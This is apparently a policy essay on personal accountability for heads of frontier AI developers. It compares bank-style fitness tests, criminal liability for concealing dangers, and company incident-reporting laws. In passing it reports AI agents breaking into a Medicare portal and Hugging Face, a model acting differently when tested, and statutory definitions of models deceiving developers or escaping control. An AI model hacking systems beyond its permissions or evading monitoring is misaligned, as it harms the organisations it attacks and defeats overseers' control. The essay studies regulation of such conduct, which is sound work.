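The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area since 2014, and it assesses the people who join their boards. It considers each person's experience, reputation, available time, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, and whether the board as a whole knows enough to run the bank. The British test has a similar requirement for collective knowledge, but the ECB puts more weight on conflicts of interest, which it treats as a separate criterion.

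The ECB applies national laws that implement an EU directive, some of which have allowed directors to take up their seats before the assessment was complete. Late vetting would be a serious weakness at an AI developer, where a new chief executive might approve the release of a model in the first month.

Regulation of American brokers relies more on listed facts and less on judgement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees, registers the people who sell securities and those who supervise them. They have to pass examinations, and their firm files a Form U4, which covers criminal charges, regulatory actions, certain customer complaints, dismissals over alleged misconduct, and bankruptcies. A person generally has 30 days to report a new event after learning of it, or 10 days if the event disqualifies people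 from the industry. Wilfully leaving out a material fact is itself a ground for disqualification. Investors can look up much of the record online.

Form U4 has the clear deadlines that SC4 lacks, and a broker who misses one has little room to argue. But its questions concern the individual's own history. A broker who discovers that the firm's trading software is about to fail has nothing to enter on the form. A copy of Form U4 for AI executives would show whether a developer's chief executive had a fraud conviction, but would not have told anyone about the Medicare breach. (Some people have proposed a FINRA-style body for AI, which would need powers well beyond registration for this reason.)

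### Judging the head of a frontier developer

Honesty would be the easiest part of the fitness and propriety test to apply to AI executives. If a chief executive had told a regulator that a model passed a safety test when they knew it had failed, paragraph 2.1.3G(13) would apply directly. Lying to the public or investors about the result would also count, because dishonesty outside regulated activities is always relevant.

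Most disputed statements about AI safety are less clear than that. An executive may predict that a model will be safe and turn out to be wrong, or promise a safety measure and drop it two years later when competitors catch up. Neither is dishonest unless the executive did not believe the prediction or never meant to keep the promise, and a regulator would need internal documents to show that. Frequent reversals might still suggest that an executive is unreliable, but a regulator that treated every abandoned promise as evidence of bad character would give companies a strong reason to stop making promises.

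For example, OpenAI's first email about the Medicare breach gave an assurance about credentials that the company later contradicted. The result of a fitness test would depend on what the person who approved the email knew at the time. An honest mistake that the company corrected would not make anyone unfit. The email also went to an agency that runs a health insurance scheme, which is not obviously a "regulatory body", so a version of paragraph 2.1.3G(13) for AI would have to cover dealings with governments more broadly.

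There is also a good case for the drafters to include inquiry findings in their list. Until September 2026, the FCA's list included adverse findings from official investigations and public inquiries. That item now mentions only civil proceedings, though the list is not exhaustive and a regulator could still consider an inquiry's findings. AI executives have so far answered to few regulators, and a parliamentary inquiry like Australia's may be the only body that has examined how a company handled a particular incident.

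A regulator would find a dismissal harder to assess. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. A law firm that reviewed the events for the company later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. The FCA's list includes dismissal from a position of trust, so a regulator with similar powers would have had to look into the board's complaint and could have demanded the evidence. It might have cleared him, but its decision would not have depended on whether the staff would work for someone else.

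Competence is difficult to assess because there is no agreed standard for what qualifies a person to run a frontier developer. Experience at another developer is the obvious credential, but it shows only that a person has built powerful models and is weak evidence that they did so carefully. A chief executive needs to understand a report that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and to know what to do next. They probably don't need to be able to train a model, just as the head of a bank doesn't need to write its credit software.

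A regulator could examine this in an interview. Some of the questions could come from *Who Can Say No?*, a 2026 paper that asks who inside an organisation can stop the training or deployment of a frontier system, what triggers that decision, and whether it would hold if competitors carried on. A candidate who could not answer these for their own company would have trouble passing. Anyone who runs several large companies at once, as Elon Musk does, might also struggle to meet the requirement of adequate time.

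Testing for financial soundness would add little to the vetting of AI executives. Financial regulators test for it because someone with heavy debts might be tempted by clients' money. The head of a frontier developer is more likely to be rich, and the temptation comes from shares that may rise in value when a new model comes out on time. The ECB's approach to conflicts of interest fits this better. An AI regulator could ask how much a candidate stands to gain from a release, and whether someone without such a stake can stop the release.

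When the Senior Managers Regime began in 2016, people already in equivalent approved posts could move across without a fresh assessment. An AI regime that did the same would exempt the founders and chief executives who built the industry, the people the regime's supporters most want to assess.

### Founders with voting control

A prohibition order could remove a chief executive from the post but would not take away their votes as a shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the votes at Meta through a class of shares with extra voting rights. If an order made him step down as chief executive, he could still use those votes to choose the board. The board would choose his successor, who would know that Zuckerberg could have them replaced.

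UK financial law deals with this through separate rules on ownership. Anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank needs the regulator's approval, and the regulator can sometimes restrict a shareholder's voting rights. A vetting law for AI would need similar rules, and would also need to cover owners who help run the firm, as the Senior Managers Regime does. Otherwise, a barred founder could keep giving instructions informally.

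Regulators can enforce these decisions because a bank needs a licence to operate and could lose it by keeping an unfit chief executive. Where a frontier developer needs no licence, the regulator would need other penalties, such as fines or a criminal offence of employing a barred person. A British or Australian regulator could also refuse to approve the head of a local subsidiary, but it couldn't force a company in California to change its chief executive. It could only make approval a condition of selling in its own market, and a small country that blocked the product would hurt the many local businesses that depend on it.

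### Proposals to bar individuals

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses barring people from office as one way a regulator could keep bad actors out of a market. It cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that followed the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, under which the SEC can bar people from serving as directors or officers of publicly traded companies. The paper uses this example to show that a regulator can exclude someone from an activity even if that activity needs no licence.

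They would deny market access only in particularly egregious cases. Their example is a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage, and ignores explicit instructions from a regulator. A chief executive who reported an incident four weeks late would fall far short of that threshold.

Anderljung and colleagues' main proposal for control in advance is a licence to deploy frontier models and possibly to develop them. They say the licence could attach to the activity or to the company, and they do not suggest licensing executives. *Who Can Say No?* comes closer to individuals, since it asks which named person or body owned the decision when a company deploys a system despite a serious warning and the system causes harm. The answer would establish who was responsible, as a statement of responsibilities does in finance, but not whether that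 person was fit for the post.

A bar modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley would be much cheaper to run than approval in advance, because the regulator would only have to examine people who had done something wrong, but it would give no protection against a first offence. The American version covers only publicly traded companies, so an AI version would need to cover private developers as well.

### Objections

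The most worrying objection is that a government could misuse the power. A minister who can have the head of an AI company removed can also threaten to do so, perhaps to get a model changed or to punish criticism. Some of the wording in the British test is broad enough to allow this. Under the FCA's guidance, conduct of a type likely to damage public confidence in the financial system is likely to make a person unfit, even without proof that it did measurable damage. An AI regulator under political pressure could use similar wording to find an executive unfit for publicly attacking the government's policy.

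Defenders of vetting can reply that finance has lived with this risk for decades. The FCA makes its decisions on individuals independently of ministers, and its guidance protects the lawful expression of controversial views on social media. People can also appeal, though the appeal is limited. In Frensham's case the tribunal had to consider whether the prohibition was reasonably open to the FCA, which is easier for a regulator to show than that the prohibition was right. An AI law could let a court decide the matter afresh and could leave out the public-confidence ground. It could also rely on listed events, as FINRA does, though it would then miss some plainly untrustworthy people who have never triggered one.

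Another objection is that very few people can do these jobs, so a company might struggle to replace a candidate the regulator rejected. But the regulator only has to reject candidates who fall below a minimum standard. It can also approve someone with conditions, for example that a person with stronger technical knowledge joins the board. I think the greater danger is that, with so few candidates, a regulator might never dare to refuse anyone, and companies would soon notice that the test was not being enforced.

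Finally, vetting examines people, not models. A chief executive can be honest, experienced and solvent and still release something dangerous. No interview would have revealed that an experimental OpenAI model would break into a statistics portal. Vetting would have to be combined with safety standards and tests, and regulators would need to understand the technology. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise is at greater risk of capture by the industry it oversees.

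British banking gives some reason to expect only modest results from vetting. The regulator had approved the executives who ran the banks that failed in 2008. The approval process was weaker then than it is now, but the main problem at those banks was bad judgement about risk, which is hard to predict from someone's record. Vetting can much more easily find out whether someone has misled regulators, provided that a regulator oversaw their earlier work and recorded it.

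## The case for criminal penalties on executives who conceal dangers

Supporters of criminal penalties argue that a company can treat a fine as a cost of business, but an executive can't treat prison that way. A company can usually pay an executive's legal bills and insure them against civil claims, and an executive who loses the job keeps their shares, but nobody can serve a prison sentence for someone else. The fines that AI companies currently face illustrate the argument. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is about what OpenAI was spending every two days in October 2026 to search its old logs.

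An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, compares the heads of AI companies to drunk drivers. The state jails drunk drivers because they greatly increase the chance of an accident, and the writer would apply the same principle to companies that test models without proper safeguards. The writer also distrusts the people President Trump would put in charge of regulating AI, and points out that state prosecutors could act without them.

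Concealing a danger is more like hitting somebody and leaving without calling the police than like drunk driving, which is a better comparison for reckless testing. Leaving the scene is usually a separate crime, even for a sober driver. An executive could likewise approve a careful test, learn that it went wrong, and hide the result.

In a Fortune commentary, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) calls for consequences for individuals who release AI systems they know to be seriously dangerous, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who "hide problems from regulators and the public". Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. He argues that corporate penalties are often so small relative to a company's turnover that they become "just another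 line item", while AI leaders stand to make billions from decisions that put other people at risk. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

Tsetis also says that personal liability changed how he ran Nutrafol. He had a checklist of what to test, but because he was personally liable, he worried about what it had missed and made sure that problems reached him early. This is one founder's memory of his own company, so it is weak evidence about anyone else. He is asking for tougher treatment of executives whose companies he partly owns, which could hurt his investments, but he also expects accountability to build public trust in those companies, which would be good for his shares.

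### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The best-known American proposal for criminal liability is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced on 1 October 2026. It responds to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, which existing hacking law doesn't clearly cover.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into anything, Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson he would not bring a charge under the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, disagreed. He thought the first company whose agents broke into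 a system could claim surprise, but that after several incidents no developer could say it didn't know what its agents were capable of.

Hawley held a Senate hearing on the problem the day before he announced the bill. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But he said the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He recommended strict liability for developers, under which a victim would not have to prove the developer was at fault.

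In a newspaper article that week, Hawley wrote that prosecutors should be able to charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. The bill appears to go slightly further. According to MeriTalk's later summary, it has three main parts:

1. Operators who knowingly run an AI agent would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
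2. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
3. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

The words "had reason to know" would cover some developers who never found out what their agents could do. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". But the provisions apply to operators and developers, which are mostly companies, so a prosecutor seeking to imprison an executive would probably still have to prove that person's own part in the failure.

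None of these provisions makes it an offence to withhold information from a regulator. Under the bill, prosecutors could have asked whether OpenAI had reason to know in June 2026 that its experimental model might break into a site like the Medicare portal, and whether its safeguards were reasonable. The four-week delay between the security team's write-up and its email to Services Australia would not have been an offence. A company would face the same charge whether it reported a break-in within an hour or hid it for a year.

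Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley argued for liability at his hearing, while Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and safeguards. Several senators supported Painter, but nobody seems to have proposed making it a crime for an executive to withhold that information.

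Other American proposals also separate criminal penalties from the duty to report. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Representative Ro Khanna plans criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports. According to the same briefing, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, would require developers to report incidents, but the briefing mentions no prison terms for failing to do so. Florida has sued Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI, but the case is civil. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes it as a suit for an injunction,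 largely over how OpenAI builds and advertises its products.

The Hawley–Murphy bill had not become law by early December 2026. Hawley's press release, reposted by Targeted News Service, said that the senators had "announced" the bill, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced it. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both houses, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs in the new Congress either way. They might find more support there, but Trump could veto the bill. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has resisted anything that could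 hinder the industry.

### Existing laws that punish individuals for withholding information

Laws in several industries already allow penalties for individuals who withhold information from a regulator. These laws differ in what triggers the duty to report and in how much a prosecutor must prove about the person's state of mind.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | State of mind | Maximum penalty for an individual |
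|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 206 of the US Energy Reorganization Act 1974, with the rules in 10 CFR Part 21 | A director or responsible officer obtains information reasonably indicating a defect or violation that could create a substantial safety hazard | Immediately under the Act; two days under the rules | Knowing and conscious failure for a civil penalty; wilful violation for a crime | Civil penalty of more than $300,000; two years in prison if wilful |
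| Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act | A company obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, normally after no more than 10 working days of investigation | Knowing and wilful | Five years in prison |
| US law on obstructing a federal agency | The agency already has a proceeding under way | None | Acting corruptly | Five years in prison |
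| US law on misprision (concealment) of a felony | A person knows that somebody has committed a federal felony | As soon as possible | Knowledge, plus an active step to conceal | Three years in prison |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023, information offences | The regulator, Ofcom, demands information | The date in Ofcom's notice | Failure to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence | Two years in prison for the most serious offences |

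The nuclear law comes closest to a personal duty to volunteer information, because it applies to directors and responsible officers before the regulator has asked anything. It is stricter than SC4 about relying on colleagues, because it excuses a director only if they actually know that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been adequately informed.

Part 21 also sets deadlines for reporting defects within the company and to the NRC. Staff who discover a possible defect have up to 60 days to evaluate it, or to send the NRC an interim report if they need longer. Once they conclude that it is reportable, the company has five working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to follow up in writing. Under these deadlines, if OpenAI's security team had finished its evaluation when it wrote up the Medicare breach on 12 August, an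 officer would have had to report by about 21 August. If the team was still evaluating, its email of 10 September would have been in time. A company could delay reporting by prolonging its evaluation, but the 60-day limit restricts the delay.

Section 206 is an awkward precedent for people who want prison terms. Even for nuclear power, Congress set a civil financial penalty as the ordinary punishment for directors who knowingly stay silent, and prosecutors must prove a wilful violation to seek prison.

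The best-known criminal case over information from a nuclear plant began in 2001, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators about cracks in the nozzles on top of their reactors. Staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio gave misleadingly reassuring answers, and a few months later workers there found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Juries convicted an engineering manager and a systems engineer of deceiving the NRC, and both received probation. The operating company paid $28 million under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution. Prosecutors charged no senior executives.

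### The Gree executives

A clearer example of executives sentenced to prison for failing to report a danger comes from a case under the Consumer Product Safety Act. Charley Loh and Simon Chu were the chief executive and chief administrative officer of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent company. According to the Department of Justice, both men knew by September 2012 that the machines could overheat and catch fire, and knew that they had to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately. They waited at least six months, while the machines stayed on sale.

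In 2021 Gree's companies agreed to pay $91 million to resolve criminal charges. A Los Angeles jury convicted Loh and Chu in November 2023 of failing to report the defect but acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38.

The acquittal on fraud means the prison sentences rest on the failure to report, which makes the case a more useful precedent. The statute puts the reporting duty on the company but lets prosecutors charge any director, officer or agent who knowingly and wilfully authorises a violation. A legislature could copy that arrangement for AI without creating a separate personal duty like SC4.

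The facts were unusually simple, however. Customers had reported fires, and the danger was clear without expert debate. The Department of Justice called the case the first criminal prosecution of individuals for failing to report under the Act, which Congress passed in 1972. Eleven years passed between the first reports and the verdict. With a similar delay, a frontier model whose developer hid a dangerous test result would be long out of use by the time a jury heard about it.

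### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

The trial of Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, over a hidden data breach resembles the Medicare case more closely. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber's data security because of an earlier breach. In November, ten days after he testified under oath to the FTC, Sullivan learned that hackers had taken the records of about 57 million passengers and drivers. His team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber disclosed the breach a year later, after a new chief executive had arrived.

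A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The judge also questioned why prosecutors had not charged Travis Kalanick, who was chief executive when Uber paid the hackers.

Both of Sullivan's crimes involved more than failing to tell a regulator about a breach. The obstruction charge depended on an FTC investigation of Uber that was already open, and misprision requires an active step to conceal the felony, which in this case was the false agreement. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case if the FTC had not been investigating Uber and Sullivan had merely kept quiet.

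In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld both convictions. Sullivan had argued that the agreement made the hackers' access authorised and that there was therefore no felony to conceal. The court held that a company cannot authorise an intrusion after it has happened.

Misprision requires an underlying felony, which would be a serious obstacle in an AI case. If Bailey is right that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't cover break-ins that no human intended, an executive who hides one is not concealing a felony. The Hawley–Murphy bill could change this indirectly by making reckless hacking by an AI agent a felony. An executive who took steps to cover up such hacking might then be guilty of misprision, although anyone who took part in the original offence could invoke the right against self-incrimination.

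### Named managers under the UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 deals with scattered knowledge by letting Ofcom make a company choose a responsible person in advance. When Ofcom demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure that the company complies. If the company then commits an offence, for example by giving false information or destroying documents, the named manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who never checked what the company sent to Ofcom could therefore be convicted without knowing that it was false.

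This goes well beyond the American laws on concealment, but it only applies to answers. The Act would also need a duty to volunteer information before it could serve as a model for cases like the Medicare breach.

The technology industry objected mainly to a different part of the law. In January 2023 a group of MPs proposed an amendment, New Clause 2, to make senior managers criminally liable for much wider failures to protect children. techUK (2023), a trade association, objected that managers could face prosecution even when they had used their best endeavours to comply, and that there was no escalation process before criminal liability. It also warned that senior people would avoid working in Britain, and that nervous companies would monitor users and remove lawful posts.

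Yet in the same statement, techUK cited the existing liability for failing to comply with Ofcom's information requests, along with fines of up to 10% of global turnover, as evidence that the bill already had "teeth". techUK was arguing against an expansion, so this is not quite an endorsement. But it suggests that companies find personal liability easier to accept for supplying information than for the overall safety of a product, probably because a manager has much more control over whether the company answers truthfully. A fine of 10% of turnover also weakens the argument that a penalty on the company is only a routine expense.

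Parliament eventually settled on a narrower child-safety offence, which applies when a company fails to comply with certain requirements Ofcom has imposed in a formal decision. This met part of techUK's complaint about escalation, because the company gets a warning before anyone can commit the offence.

### How California dropped its perjury provision

California came close to imposing a criminal penalty for false safety information about frontier models. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to certify to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill's safety requirements. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

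Under the provision, an executive would have committed a crime only by signing a certificate they knew to be false. Opponents, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, still warned that the bill could send developers to jail for failing to predict how others would misuse their models. Wiener replied that an honest mistake is not perjury and that Californians sign many ordinary government forms under penalty of perjury.

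In August 2024, he nevertheless replaced the perjury penalty with civil penalties, as part of amendments that responded to Anthropic and other critics. He said that opponents had misrepresented the original provision. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill the following month, mainly because it applied to models according to their size and cost rather than how people used them.

The episode shows that a narrow criminal provision can lose a bill a lot of support even if it would send few people to prison. Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November 2026, seems to have drawn that lesson. The agenda that a Crowell & Moring briefing attributes to him relies on fines and whistleblower protections. But the politics have changed since 2024. The same briefing cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and a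 senator from each party now supports criminal penalties for developers.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A crime of concealment would avoid the main weakness of the hacking laws, which is that when an AI agent breaks into a server, prosecutors may find nobody who intended it. People decide afterwards whether to tell the regulator, so in this respect concealment suits criminal law better than the break-in itself.

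Proving what those people knew would still be hard. A prosecutor would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that a particular executive knew of the danger and deliberately kept it from the regulator. The case against Loh and Chu included reports of fires, and the case against Sullivan included a false document. OpenAI's explanation for the Medicare delay, that it wanted more facts first, would be enough for an acquittal if jurors thought it might be true. An executive who withheld an ambiguous test result could also say they thought it was harmless, and could easily find an expert to agree.

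A criminal offence also needs more precise wording than SC4. It would be unfair to imprison somebody for misjudging what a new AI regulator expected to be told. Britain did not make breaching SC4 a crime, even for bankers.

Prosecutions are rare even where the offence is clear. In 2013 Britain made it a crime for senior bankers to cause their bank to fail through reckless decisions, with a maximum sentence of seven years, but prosecutors appear never to have used the law. It may still deter misconduct, so the lack of cases doesn't prove that it has failed. But an executive deciding whether to withhold bad news will consider how likely prison is as well as how bad it would be, and the record in finance, nuclear power and consumer products suggests that prison is very unlikely.

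The other large gap concerns managers who never asked about dangers. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the Supreme Court has said that the person must have believed the fact was highly likely to be true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who never arranged to receive incident reports has done neither. Severe penalties for executives who know of a danger could even make ignorance more attractive.

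Legislators can close this gap by no longer requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge, as American food and drug law does. That law also covers supplements like the ones Tsetis sold. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the violation or even knew about it. The trial court fined him $250, and the maximum prison term for a first offence of this kind is one year. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew their eggs were contaminated.

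Courts tolerate convictions without proof of knowledge largely because the penalties are light. A legislature that wanted to threaten AI executives with five years in prison would almost certainly have to require proof that they knew what they were hiding, and the law would then not cover managers who had avoided finding out. Part 21 makes it hard for a responsible officer to remain ignorant by requiring the company to evaluate possible defects and deliver the results to that officer within a fixed time. It reserves prison for people who wilfully break the rules.

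## The case for placing the duty on the company alone

Three American states and the European Union now have laws that require safety reporting from AI developers, and all of them place the duty on the company rather than its managers. A company that fails to report can be fined. Supporters argue that only the company as a whole has all the relevant information, and that it can deal with its own staff faster than a court could.

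### What four laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the three American laws and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

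The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first of these laws to require independent safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats all three laws as versions of one template. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

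The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds fixed deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

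The table compares the four laws. The Illinois deadlines and penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom, and how fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
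| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
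| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must tell the appropriate police or public safety authority. Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

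California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
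3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone, so the laws leave out many near misses and probably the Medicare breach.

New York's deadline is also harder to put off than California's. The 72 hours start when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company could not spend four weeks confirming the facts before reporting, as OpenAI did. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and a company might argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended. Both states let the developer amend a report later, so an early one can be incomplete.

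Large developers in both states must also send the government a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. A developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the office must agree to it. These summaries are the closest either law comes to requiring developers to volunteer information before an incident. In California, developers submit them through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and members of the public can report incidents there too.

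Oddly, California protects some employees for revealing dangers that it doesn't require their companies to report. Staff who work on the risk of critical incidents can tell the state attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, and the developer may not retaliate. But the developer itself has no duty to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. It could lawfully keep the danger to itself, at least until its next quarterly summary.

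### Where individuals appear in these laws

None of the four laws sets a penalty for an executive who doesn't disclose an incident. California's penalty section covers only large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to report incidents but faces no penalty under that section if it doesn't, and New York's law has the same gap.

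Even so, SB 53 mentions individuals in several places. It requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and to share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the employee has accused. Executives would find it hard to claim that they had not heard of a problem raised this way. However, the law does not require them to act on the information, and its ban on retaliation also applies to the company rather than to the manager who retaliates.

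New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement that names three contacts. The first is responsible for receiving the government's inquiries but has no duty under the Act to volunteer information. Another provision lets the state act against "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current statement or puts false information in one. The Act defines "person" to include individuals, so the state could try to use the provision against an executive. But the developer is the one that has to file the statement, so a court would probably read the provision as applying to the developer rather than its executives.

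The EU AI Act comes closest to putting a duty to speak up on an individual. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, which can be a person or a company. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. But the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on providers, so the representative risks little by staying. The code of practice asks companies to assign responsibility for managing systemic risks to particular people and committees, including members of senior management. This resembles a British statement of responsibilities, but it carries no personal liability.

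The American laws leave other legal duties in place. An executive who committed fraud in a safety report could still face prosecution, but one who failed to send the report would face no personal penalty under any of the four laws.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress had not passed an equivalent law by early December 2026. The AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act would create federal reporting duties, but both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

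The developers have also asked for federal rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for legislation, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group with its own blueprint. Anthropic also proposed a bill in October. Tom's Hardware complained in a headline that the bill applies only if 50 people die, which suggests that its threshold is close to California's.

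ARI would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would have to report safety incidents promptly, and government examiners would inspect their practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest American banks. Each developer would also name an officer responsible for its safety framework, the published document describing how it tests for and responds to dangers. ARI says this would "help provide direct accountability", but describes penalties only for developers.

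ARI also wants developers to report quarterly on how far they have automated their own research, and to report any material change within four business days. It adapted these reports and deadlines from those that public companies must meet with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but left out the requirement that the chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify each quarterly report. Under securities law, officers who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison.

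On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the executives who signed it face no legal penalty if their companies break it.

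### Why the company may be the right target

Knowledge of a dangerous event can be so scattered among a company's staff that no one person knows enough to be at fault. A personal duty might then apply to nobody, but a legislature can treat the company as knowing everything its staff know.

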